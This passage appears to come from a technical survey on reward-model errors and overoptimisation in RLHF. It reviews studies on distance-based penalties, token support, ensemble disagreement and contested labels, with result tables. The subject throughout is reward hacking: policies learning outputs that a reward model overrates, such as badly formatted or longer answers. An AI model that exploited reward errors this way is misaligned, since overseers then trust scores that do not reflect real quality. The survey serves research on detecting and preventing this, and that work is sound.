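The researchers tried N from 1 to 512 on GSM8K and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (reasoning outside mathematics). Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at that method's best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

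| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Selecting by reward alone led to clear overoptimisation on all three benchmarks. The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K, where adding the reward to the penalty helped slightly. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward made selection worse.

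All the candidates in this best-of-N experiment answer the same question, so a score can only help by distinguishing between responses. This is an advantage over Xu and colleagues' test on preference benchmarks, where uncertainty may mostly have separated hard subjects from easy ones. Typicality evidently does distinguish between responses, since the most typical of 512 answers to a BigBench-Hard question was right 22.1% of the time, while a random answer is right at most 17.3% of the time. That upper bound follows because the best accuracies in the table include N = 1, where every method picks a random answer.

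### Why typicality beat the reward

The penalty improved accuracy even without the reward, which complicates the claim that distance detects reward-model errors. A penalty that works by finding errors should be most useful in combination with the reward, because it would remove the overrated answers and the reward could then be used to choose among the rest. On BigBench-Hard, however, the reward was so misleading that it was best to ignore it, and any other signal related to correctness would have been an improvement.

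Much of that relation may come from formatting. The system prompt for GSM8K required the policy to end its answer with four hash signs and a number. On a question about laundry, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was a long, wrong solution without the hash signs, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution with the hash signs from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues also observe that on easy problems, most answers contain the right number, and the penalty filters out those that break the format.

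The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard also points to a formatting problem. Many of the questions offer a handful of options, so guessing should score far higher. This suggests that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that the checker couldn't parse, rather than to readable answers that were all wrong. A rule that discards badly formatted answers before applying the reward would test this and would be much simpler than training a second network.

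Majority voting, which picks the answer the policy gives most often, is a less likely explanation. The second network has no access to the other answers to a test question, so it can't identify the most common one. It can only respond to general qualities such as format, length and whether the steps resemble the policy's usual working.

Ignoring the format would still be a failure of the reward model, and distance did detect it. But the policy follows the format most of the time, so its typical answers are well formatted. Typicality would be a poor guide if the policy's usual answers were bad and its best ones were rare, as may be the case on problems it can barely solve.

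### Tokens without support in the training data

Dai and colleagues measure from the reward model's own training data, and they check the results against a gold reward. They add a second output to the reward model, which predicts the next token in the preference data. A token is supported if this output gives it a positive probability after the text so far, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. (A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the test needs a cut-off.)

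The gold reward model, based on Llama3-8B, labelled 30,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and a 7-billion-parameter policy then trained against each. The researchers paired responses that the policy wrote during training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, then checked whether the small reward model ranked each pair in the same order as the gold model.

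For supported responses, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but for unsupported responses agreement fell to 58.1%. The number of unsupported tokens per response also rose sharply as overoptimisation set in.

Of the three studies, only this one tests distance directly against ranking errors on a policy's outputs. The relation is real but modest, since the two accuracies imply an AUROC of at most about 0.60 for separating wrong rankings from right ones, whatever share of the responses is unsupported. The reward model was still right about most unsupported responses, so rejecting all of them would discard 58 correct rankings for every 42 wrong ones. Counting unsupported tokens might work better than this yes-or-no test.

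The test is also more likely to count longer responses as unsupported. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. Reward models often favour long answers, so a policy that only learns to write more will produce more unsupported responses, which the reward model may also overrate for their length. Dividing the number of unsupported tokens by the length of the response would remove most of this effect.

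### Distance and error both grow with training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its outputs move away from the starting policy's even if the reward model is perfect. Reward-model errors also tend to become more common during training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Distance and the error rate can therefore rise together even if distance does not predict which outputs the reward model gets wrong.

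Dai and colleagues average over responses from the whole of training, so their averages are vulnerable to this problem. In the following invented example, support makes no difference to accuracy at either stage.

| Stage | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 900, of which 78% ranked correctly | 100, of which 78% ranked correctly |
| Late | 200, of which 55% ranked correctly | 800, of which 55% ranked correctly |
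| Both | 1,100, of which 74% ranked correctly | 900, of which 58% ranked correctly |

The overall figures are close to the real ones, but the difference between them comes entirely from the stage of training. To rule this out, one would compare supported and unsupported responses from the same checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved at one point in training).

Miao and colleagues' comparison of exploiting and normal responses avoids the problem because both kinds come from the fully trained policy, but their warning signal, the share of outliers, does not. That share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and in separate comparisons judged by GPT-4, the policy trained on the standard reward model got worse late in training. But response length and the number of training steps would also have been higher by then. They also report that the signal rose when outliers appeared, which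 is true by definition.

Using the signal to decide when to stop training is a better test than only observing it. Miao and colleagues did this with Llama2-7B, stopping when the outlier share indicated exploitation. The resulting policy did better against the supervised model than a policy trained to the end or one trained with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, which shows that the signal is useful in practice. A comparison with stopping after a fixed number of steps would show whether the signal provides information that the step count doesn't.

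They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the Llama2-7B policy with this penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against the policy without it and lost 16.3%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, where there was less exploitation to prevent, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. These results support a link between distance and the harm, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

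Distance stops being an independent check once it is part of the reward, because the policy learns to keep it small. A low outlier share then shows only that the penalty worked, and any remaining exploits will be ones that distance doesn't detect. *InfoRM* also acknowledges that its warning comes with some delay, since someone has to generate and score test responses before the exploitation shows up.

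Dai and colleagues penalise individual tokens. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each possible next token, which is the reward the policy can expect if it writes that token and continues. Their algorithm gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid these tokens. Once it does, the supported tokens have the same values as they would without the penalty. With all three sizes of reward model, the gold reward kept rising and the number of unsupported tokens stayed low throughout, while most of the alternative methods eventually overoptimised.

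This is some evidence that unsupported tokens contribute to overoptimisation rather than merely accompany it. But almost any restraint on the policy would reduce overoptimisation somewhat, so the most informative comparison is with a different restraint.

### The effect of the representation

Yu and colleagues tested whether their method needs the reward model's features. In the original version of the technique, the second network instead learns to imitate a network with random weights. They tried both targets on GSM8K in a separate set of runs with N = 512.

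| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Reward model's features | Random network's features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The random features recovered less than half of the lost accuracy at any weight. A random network represents every kind of difference between texts, most of them irrelevant to quality. The reward model's features presumably emphasise differences that affect its scores, such as the presence of a clear final answer. Miao and colleagues' bottleneck goes further by removing information that isn't needed to predict the preference labels. In both studies, distance worked best when it was measured using features learned from preference data.

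The depth of the representation also mattered. In a smaller test, with 100 problems and 100 responses to each, final accuracy was 77% when the target was the reward model's second layer and 84% when it was the tenth. Early layers of a language model mostly represent the words themselves, so this result fits the idea that distance between texts is less useful than distance between the reward model's deeper representations of them.

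The most powerful versions of the second network had lower prediction error than simpler versions, but also lower final accuracy. Their error averaged 0.127 and their final accuracies were 78.4% and 80.2%, while simpler versions had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 and accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a powerful network can also predict the features of unfamiliar answers, so the error no longer distinguishes them. Prediction error therefore measures distance only if the network fails to generalise to unfamiliar answers, and a developer can't tell from the training loss whether it generalises too much or too little.

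### The effect of the reference set

The theory behind both penalties assumes that the reference set covers the region where the reward model is reliable. Neither experiment satisfies that assumption.

Miao and colleagues justify their penalty with a confidence bound like that of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which measures distance using the covariance of feature differences in the training comparisons. Miao and colleagues replace that covariance with twice the covariance of the supervised model's output features. The two are equal on average if the preferred and rejected responses are independent samples from the supervised model and the features average zero. But their supervised models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while their reward models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons of other models' responses.

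The two responses in a comparison also share a prompt, so they aren't independent. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in every comparison but still add to the covariance of the supervised outputs. A direction that no comparison has tested can therefore look well tested, as it can with Zhang and colleagues' matrix.

The mismatch in Yu and colleagues' work is more basic. Their proof assumes that the learned reward is correct for feature vectors within some subspace V and may be wrong outside it. The second network trains only on examples from V, which never changes how it responds to directions outside V, so its error grows with the distance from V. That distance also limits the reward model's error, so subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance from the learned reward removes any overrating.

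In the proof, however, the policy's own samples lie partly outside V, which is why best-of-N can exploit the reward model. The experiment trains the second network on these samples. If the network learned them perfectly, it would have no error to use as a penalty. The method works in practice because the network learns typical answers better than rare ones, an effect the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. In its simplified setting, ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, but more slowly than it should.

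Using typical outputs as the reference set penalises a response for being unusually good. This matters less if the reward model was trained on outputs from the same policy, because it would then be unreliable on such responses anyway. It matters more with a public reward model, whose training data may include many responses better than those the policy usually writes.

Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point. They compared their method, which penalizes unsupported tokens, with Kullback-Leibler penalties of several strengths. With the Kullback-Leibler penalties, the gold reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed near its starting point, but with their method it kept rising at much larger divergences. A policy can therefore move far from its initial outputs without exploiting the reward model, provided it stays within the kind of text the reward model was trained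 on.

The two methods differ in more than their reference sets, since one lowers the reward for any change in the policy's probabilities and the other acts only on particular tokens. A cleaner experiment would use the same penalty in two runs, measuring distance from the starting policy's outputs in one and from the reward model's training data in the other.

Even the training data is an incomplete reference when the prompts are new. Dai and colleagues point out that the reward model may be unreliable on every response to an unfamiliar prompt. In that case, a penalty can't steer the policy towards text that the reward model scores reliably, and the only remedies are to collect new comparisons or to leave such prompts out of training.

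## Which errors lie close to the training data?

Reward models often misrank pairs that resemble their training data, and a distance score misses these errors. They also often rank unfamiliar pairs correctly, even though a distance score would flag them as likely errors. Both happen because errors also depend on how hard a pair is, how its responses are worded and whether people agree on which response is better.

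### Difficulty can outweigh distance

Xu and colleagues' preference model was more accurate on RewardBench than on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, its training source, so distance alone did not determine its accuracy.

| Test data | Accuracy | By category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (held out) | 79.3% | – |
| RewardBench | 87.3% | Chat 95.8%, reasoning 90.0%, safety 89.4%, chat hard 73.8% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | Safety 91.2%, chat 67.1%, maths 59.5%, code 54.2% |

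HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety, coding or arithmetic examples, according to *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reworded preference pairs. Safety pairs should therefore be far from the training data, yet the model ranked about 90% of them correctly on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, probably because a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. Coding and maths pairs should also be far from it, but the model's accuracy on them was 90% on RewardBench and 54% to 60% on RM-Bench. The two benchmarks cover similar coding and maths subjects, so most of that difference must come from the difficulty of the pairs.

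Liu, Yao and colleagues designed RM-Bench to be difficult. Many benchmarks pair a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench's chat, maths and code categories, GPT-4o wrote both answers. One pair explains Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. The right answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

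RM-Bench's three styles are concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Xu and colleagues' model scored 87.2% on easy pairs, where the right answer has the more elaborate style; 72.0% on normal pairs, where the styles match; and 44.9% on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

For any one prompt, the easy and hard pairs contain the same mix of styles on the same subject. A score that combines the two responses' separate distances from the training data should therefore be about the same for easy and hard pairs, although accuracy differs by 42 points.

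Measuring the difference between the two responses might work better. Suppose correctness and elaborateness are the only features, so easy pairs differ by (1, 1) and hard pairs by (1, −1). If the two features nearly always went together in training, the information-weighted distance will be large for hard pairs, as in the earlier example of quality and length. But if annotators often preferred an elaborate wrong answer to a plain right one, the model will learn that preference with confidence. With weights of 1 on correctness and 2 on elaborateness, the predicted gap in favour of the right answer is 3 on easy pairs, 1 on normal pairs and −1 on hard pairs. More such comparisons would shrink the distance without correcting the error, and every member of an ensemble could learn the same bias.

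Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so a lower accuracy suggests a bias like this. Such scores were common when Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the best overall accuracy scored 46.6% on hard pairs, and only 28.4% on hard maths pairs. But hard pairs are not harder for every model. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model in the top twenty, scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

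In Xu and colleagues' routing experiment, sending every hard pair to the stronger judge would have raised accuracy on those pairs from 44.9% to 78.9%. Sending only the 44% of the benchmark with the highest distance-based uncertainty scores raised it to 65.3%. The other 13.6 points would have come from hard pairs with lower scores, so at least about a quarter of the model's errors on hard pairs were in the 56% of the benchmark rated closest to the training data. On easy pairs, the same router achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

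### When the two responses are nearly identical

The Schrödinger pair is also hard because its two answers are similar. *When Distance Distracts* (December 2025) argues that reward models learn such pairs poorly under Bradley-Terry training, because similar responses produce small updates. The distance in the paper's title is between the two responses in a pair, not between the responses and the training data.

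The earlier formula for this effect covered only the final reward weights, but the paper extends it to the whole network. If g is the predicted reward gap, r(preferred) − r(rejected), the update is proportional to the prediction error, 1 − σ(g), times ∇g, which measures how sensitive the gap is to each parameter. If responses with similar features also react similarly to a change in the earlier layers, the size of the whole update is at most

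(1 − σ(g)) · k · ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖,

where k depends on the reward weights and the smoothness of the network.

For the earlier layers this is only an upper limit, but measurements support it. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those whose responses were farther apart produced larger updates. The correlation between this distance and the size of ∇g was 0.93 for a reward model built on Gemma-2B. For one built on Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later.

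The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's penalty by

μ / ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent training pairs. If the average is 10, a pair whose responses are 2 apart counts five times as much as before, and one whose responses are 20 apart counts half as much.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard → NormBT | All of RewardBench, standard → NormBT |
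|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 72.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 75.2% → 77.0% |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 78.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 80.3% → 81.5% |

The gains were largest in reasoning, where the two responses are usually closest together. In a smaller experiment repeated with five random seeds, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average. The correction raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs only from 29.5% to 32.5%, so weak updates explain little of the style problem.

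One pair that only the NormBT model ranked correctly contains two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. The only difference is that the incorrect program checks whether n is prime instead of j. Exercises like this could be common in the training data, in which case the pair would get a low distance score. Adding more of them would bring the pair even closer to the training data, but each would teach the model little about this one-letter difference.

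NormBT gives more weight to pairs of responses that are close together, which, as the paper acknowledges, can amplify label noise when the responses are near-duplicates with no meaningful difference. The experiments used curated data and left out pairs with identical ratings, so the method may do worse on messier data.

### Paraphrases

A paraphrase is close to the original in meaning but may share few of its words, so whether it counts as distant depends on how the text is represented. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models handled paraphrases much better than their DPO models, whose rewards come from a language model's own probabilities.

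The researchers explain the DPO models' failure by working out how a training step on a preferred response A changes the DPO reward of a new response y. With the features held fixed, each token of y interacts with each token of A. The effect depends on how similar the features are at those two positions, multiplied by

ρ = s − P(y's token in A's context) − P(A's token in y's context) + o.

Here s is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and o measures the overlap between the language model's next-token predictions in the two contexts. To compute o, multiply each token's probability in one context by its probability in the other, then sum over all tokens.

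Suppose "yes" and "sure" are the only plausible next tokens, each with probability 0.5 in both contexts, so o is 0.5. If both responses use "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If one uses "yes" and the other "sure", ρ is −0.5. Training on "yes" therefore lowers the reward for "sure" when the features are similar. A good paraphrase can lose reward in this way because its words fit in the same places as the original's and so compete with them for probability.

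Razin and colleagues also prove an extreme version of this. If the features are fixed and every training response is one token long, a DPO model's accuracy on pairs of new tokens stays at 50% however long it trains. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if its features capture the relevant difference.

The researchers also reject the explanation that DPO models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a DPO model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model was 99.3% accurate on new examples but could not write a single correct route.

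The table gives average accuracies for reward models built on six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

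The DPO models trained on maths did as poorly on another set of maths problems as on a different subject, while the explicit models did slightly better on that set than on familiar data. A distance based on meaning would predict the explicit models' result but not the DPO models'. However, the explicit models lost almost 9 points on reworded chat responses, so similarity of meaning only partly protects against error.

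Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench pairs with 28 transformations, each meant to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Some used fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, while others imitated natural variation through paraphrases, typos or translation into Spanish and back. For three of the natural transformations, they required the new text's embedding to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

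All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy under the transformations, sometimes falling below 50%. Seven of them output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. One of the simplest transformations swapped the formats of right and wrong maths answers. In RewardBench, right solutions always put the final answer in a box, and wrong ones always put it under a heading. The swap reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Every original pair already contained both formats, so measuring each response's distance from the training data separately would probably not reveal the problem.

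To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the squared difference between its scores for a response and a paraphrase of that response. The table shows average accuracy before and after the transformations for two models trained on HelpSteer2.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
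| Chat hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with transformations that were nothing like paraphrases. But it reduced accuracy on the original pairs, and the standard model remained better on safety even after the transformations.

These results show that a small change to a text can cause an error, but they do not show that measuring distance from the training data would fail to detect it. Wu and colleagues measured only the similarity between each text and its rewrite, using a general-purpose sentence encoder. A rewrite could be close to the original by that measure but far from the training data in the reward model's own features. Confidence may not reveal such errors either, since LeVine and colleagues' reward model was overconfident on lightly edited summaries.

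### Contested labels

Some errors remain no matter how much training data lies nearby, because people disagree about which response is better. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, even the best reward model, which ranks A higher, will contradict 40% of individual labels.

The information-weighted distance can even make contested pairs look especially safe, because it weights each training comparison by p(1 − p), which is largest for an even split. Suppose people split evenly on 100 training comparisons of one kind and 90 to 10 on 100 of another. If each kind tests a separate feature and the prior adds 1 to each kind's total weight, the uncertainties are 1/√26 = 0.20 and 1/√10 = 0.32. The evenly split kind counts as closer to the training data, although even the best model will contradict 50% of the labels for that kind, compared with 10% for the other.

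Xu and colleagues' model did worse on HelpSteer2 than on RewardBench, perhaps partly because HelpSteer2 records people's preferences, including slight ones, while many RewardBench pairs have a clear right answer.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement between annotators to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and differences in values. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some annotators have little or no preference and choose because the task requires an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, acknowledges that for some subjective pairs nobody can determine which response is better.

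With enough labels, a reward model trained on pooled labels should predict a reward gap near zero for pairs that split labelers evenly and a large gap for unanimous pairs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model cannot distinguish the two, which is too strong as a general claim. But a gap near zero can also mean that the model has missed a real difference, as with superposition and entanglement, so the gap alone can't identify contested pairs.

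Labels can also be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public preference datasets with an independent reward model, which fairly often gave the rejected response the higher score. The paper treats many of these cases as suspect labels, though some are presumably the reward model's mistakes.

Datasets with several labels per pair would help separate these cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assembled four, including a version of HelpSteer2, and used the share of annotators who chose each response as the training target. Researchers could use the same data to test whether distance predicts errors on pairs where annotators agree. If the test includes pairs where they disagree, a distance score may look poor because it fails to predict errors that no amount of data would remove.

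### Errors that do no harm

Even a clear error may not matter to the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the standard algorithms for training a language model against a reward. In a simplified setting with one prompt and unrelated features for each output, the policy's score for output y, which determines the output's probability, changes at the rate

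π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. This formula implies that several kinds of error have little effect or even help:

- If an output's reward is wrong but still below average, the policy moves away from that output anyway. The error is usually harmless unless the output was one of the best.
- If an output is very improbable, π(y) is tiny, so an error in its reward barely affects training.
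- If a mediocre output gets too low a reward, the error can speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on that output.

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre output's score initially rises about 90 times as fast as the best one's, so the policy may get stuck on the mediocre output for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

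Shang and colleagues' guarantee that errors on improbable outputs have little effect covers only a limited amount of training. It doesn't conflict with Fluri, Lang and colleagues' example, in which a response that the starting policy wrote once in a million samples came to dominate, because that example concerns a fully optimised policy. For the guarantee to hold over longer training, the outputs' initial probability must be exponentially smaller. Best-of-N with a large N can also find rare outputs immediately, so an error that is harmless in a short training run may be serious in a longer one or under best-of-N.

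Outputs far from a policy's usual ones tend to be improbable, so early in training, a detector that measures this distance may flag errors that have little influence. It may also miss a response that the reward model overrates and the policy already produces often.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust ranking accuracy so that it ignores a ranking error if the rejected response's reward is below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. The adjusted accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest improvement. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so even an error count that leaves out probably harmless mistakes is a poor measure of damage.

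## Does disagreement among reward models track their errors?

Ensemble disagreement is how much several trained reward models differ in their scores for the same output. Because it depends on those scores rather than on the output's distance from the training data, it can reveal some errors on outputs close to that data, but not errors that all the models share. In experiments so far, disagreement has predicted errors weakly on ordinary text and better on text written to exploit a single reward model.

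When two reward models rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 30% of pairs, and a developer uses the first for scoring and the second as a check.

| Pairs on which the models disagree | First model's errors that disagreement catches | First model's error rate where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 70% | 16% |
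| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 10% | 17% | 28% |
| 0% | 0% | 30% |

In the top row, the two models err independently. In the lower rows, they share more of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, although each model is as accurate as in the top row.

### How to build an ensemble

The main design choice is what the members share. *RewardUQ* lists most of the methods in the table below. The last one, separate pretraining, comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*

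| What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|
| The random seed, which sets the new output layer and the order of the data | The pretrained model and all the comparisons |
| The random sample of comparisons | The pretrained model and many of the comparisons |
| The output head, or a small set of added weights | Most of the network |
| Which units are randomly switched off during scoring (dropout) | All the trained weights |
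| The pretraining run | The comparisons and the type of pretraining text |

Separate heads are cheap because one pass through the network serves every member. Separate pretraining runs are by far the most expensive option.

### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

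- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five members score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all of them score another response 0.5. The first response wins under the mean rule, 1 to 0.5. It loses under the worst-case rule, −3 to 0.5. It also loses under the third rule with λ = 0.5, −1 to 0.5, because its variance is 4.

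Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one principle. They imagine an adversary who replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores with a more pessimistic one, but pays β for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the members' scores r. A very large β makes any change too expensive and gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the worst case. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Here are the values for the first response above.

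| β | Exact result | Mean minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

The approximation works well for a mild penalty, but for a severe one it gives a value far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five members give a poor estimate of variance, with a typical error of about 71%. Measured disagreement can therefore differ quite a lot between two responses by chance.

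The derivation shows how to use a distribution of plausible rewards, but the ensemble still has to produce a good distribution. If all five members overrate a response by the same amount, every version of the formula overrates it too.

### Disagreement caused by arbitrary constants

The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry rewards can inflate disagreement and also change which response the ensemble selects. In this example, both members score response A higher.

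| | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 with 10 added | 13 | 11 | 2 |

With the original scores and λ = 0.5, the mean minus λ times the variance is 2.4 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of member 2's scores raises the variance from 0.25 to 30.25 for A and from 0 to 25 for B. The results become −7.6 and −6.5, so B wins even though both members score A higher. The worst-case rule also fails, because it now uses only member 1's scores, which are the lower ones for both responses.

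The spread of the gaps avoids these problems, because the gaps are 1 and 2 with or without the added constant.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning need a score for each response, so Eisenstein and colleagues, like *RewardUQ*, fix the additive constants in reward models' scores during training by adding a small penalty on (r(preferred) + r(rejected))². They note that the median and minimum of an ensemble's scores are meaningless without this step.

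### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, directly tested whether disagreement tracks error. They trained ensembles of language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on people's comparisons of summaries. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with a new random output layer, and training updated the whole network. To vary the data between members, they gave each comparison an even chance of counting twice or not at all for each member.

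Human labels make it hard to measure the error in a predicted probability. If a model gives summary A a 60% chance and the annotator picks B, the model may still be exactly right. Gleave and Irving therefore trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained the ensemble on a subset of the data. For each test comparison, they then measured two things:

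- **Disagreement:** the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. Arbitrary constants don't affect it, because the probabilities depend only on gaps.
- **Error:** the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was never higher than 0.36. If the two are roughly jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

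Larger ensembles did somewhat better, with the correlation rising from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. By Hahami and colleagues' formula, the typical error in the estimated variance falls from 100% to 22% over that range, so noise in the estimate can explain only part of the weak correlation. Resampling the comparisons made no significant difference.

This test differs from a test of ranking errors in two ways. It counts an error when the ensemble predicts 60% and the oracle predicts 80%, even though the ensemble ranked the pair correctly. It also treats the oracle as correct, but the oracle can be wrong about what people prefer, so the test misses any mistake that the oracle and the ensemble share.

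Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. The method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one with the most disagreement, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Picking the comparisons where the ensemble's predictions were least confident did no better.

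An earlier ensemble method reduced the number of labels needed on most of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks it was tested on, but its reward models were not pretrained. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model. If so, pretraining reduces the number of labels reward models need but also makes disagreement among them less informative.

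### Gains when a policy is optimised

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Their gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and they used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on identical data with different random seeds.

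In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, all three ways of combining scores improved the final gold reward over the average result for a single reward model, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noise, however, the mean rule eventually overoptimised, while the worst-case and variance rules did not.

The mean rule is a useful control because it benefits from averaging but ignores disagreement. It did well without noise, so much of the ensemble's benefit in that setting may come from averaging out its members' separate errors. With noise, the other two rules did better, which suggests that disagreement marked some overrated responses. This evidence is indirect because Coste and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen responses, not whether disagreement tracked error.

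Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the worst-case and variance rules reduced it but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a small Kullback-Leibler penalty, with a weight of 0.01, did stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its quality considerably.

### Different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a version of Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They built ensembles of five from these, whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

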